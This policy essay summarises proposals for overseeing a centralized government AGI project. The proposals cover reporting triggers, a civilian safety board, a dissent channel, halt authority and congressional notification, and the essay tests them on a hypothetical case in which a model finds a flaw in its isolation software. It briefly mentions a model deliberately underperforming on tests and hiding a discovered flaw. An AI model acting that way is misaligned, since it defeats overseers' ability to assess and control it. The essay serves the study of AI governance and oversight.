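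*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should build AGI. Under the proposal, technical staff must report to their leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which can make a model more capable without more chips.

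The number of reports depends on the factor chosen. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the project could proceed. Congress would give it binding authority by statute, and its members would have the same access to people, data centers and information as contractors on site. The board would have to approve a safety case at four points:

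1. Before the first stage of training.
2. After that stage, before any further training.
3. Before staff use the model inside the project.
4. Before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each major checkpoint. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would examine the project's safety practices. Any technical employee could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

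Employees could also object through a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one based on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. The panelists ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, someone else could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous.

### Testing the design on one decision

A hypothetical Pentagon project called SLATE HERON has finished the first stage of training a model and wants to use reinforcement learning to make the model better at finding flaws in software. The project's board has five members, and a supermajority is four votes.

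1. On January 5 the training team argues that the model cannot escape from its isolated computers. The board approves the next stage by four votes to one.
2. On February 10 the model finds an unknown flaw in the software that isolates it. The next quarterly report is not due until April, and the extra training has raised effective compute by only 5 percent. Staff must report the discovery at once only if the list of capabilities covers it.
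3. A junior engineer notices the flaw and has the run halted. Within an hour she explains why to the auditors and the risk team. The board and a senior executive official hear a few hours later.
4. Managers repair the flaw and ask to resume. Another engineer uses the dissent channel to argue that the model will probably find more flaws like it.
5. The board votes three to two in favor of resuming. That is not enough, so the run stays stopped.

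The engineer stopped a dangerous run without first persuading her manager, and people who understood the evidence made the final decision. But this depended on her noticing. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. If the model in this case had found the flaw without revealing it, the board would not have known either.

Congress could remain uninformed even though the procedure worked. Under the design, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board, selected executive officials, the auditors and the risk team, but not to any congressional committee. Legislators might learn of the February discovery from the Pentagon inspector general's twice-yearly report. If the secretary of defense had waived normal reporting on SLATE HERON, most members of the defense committees might not know it existed.

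Legislators would especially want this information if the president ordered the run to resume despite the vote. Congress would be the obvious body to defend the board's authority, since an act of Congress would have granted it, but members cannot object to an order they have not heard about. Congress could require the board to send the result of every vote, and any order overruling it, to the senior members of the defense committees within 48 hours. A vote count would reveal very little about how the model works.

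The project's purpose could also undermine its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody yet knows how to write a watertight safety case for models far more capable than today's. Following her rules would therefore delay AGI, and she thinks the project should accept the delay. She argues that a single government project would at least not have to compete with American companies that have lower standards. But if Congress founded the project to beat China, as the commission recommended, each vote to stop would look like a failure, and the president might choose board members who were unlikely to vote that way.

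### Could fuller oversight reassure other countries?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, begin with a different danger. A rival government might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. They suggest that Washington could promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, and make the promise more believable by strengthening congressional oversight. Among their options are these:

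- Forbid waived status for special access programs derived from AI.
- Set a fixed deadline for delayed notice of covert action, in place of "a timely fashion".
- Stop presidents from extending Gang of Eight restrictions beyond 180 days.
- Notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees about covert actions that plausibly amount to the use of force.

They also suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before attacking another country, but warn that the requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no troops and end within hours.

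These changes might not reassure a foreign government much, since it could read the new laws but not attend the secret briefings. Patell and Guest also admit that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. And a special rule for AI weapons, though meant to reassure foreign governments, might alarm them by suggesting that such weapons were close.

The proposals would still be useful to Congress. If SLATE HERON were barred from waived status, every member of the defense committees could seek access to it. But Patell and Guest focus mainly on weapons that AI helps to create, so a rule written for those might not cover the training of the model itself. People would also argue over the label "AI-derived". Once engineers routinely use AI in design work, the label could apply to almost every new weapon, and Pentagon officials who wanted a waiver would have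 a reason to define it narrowly.
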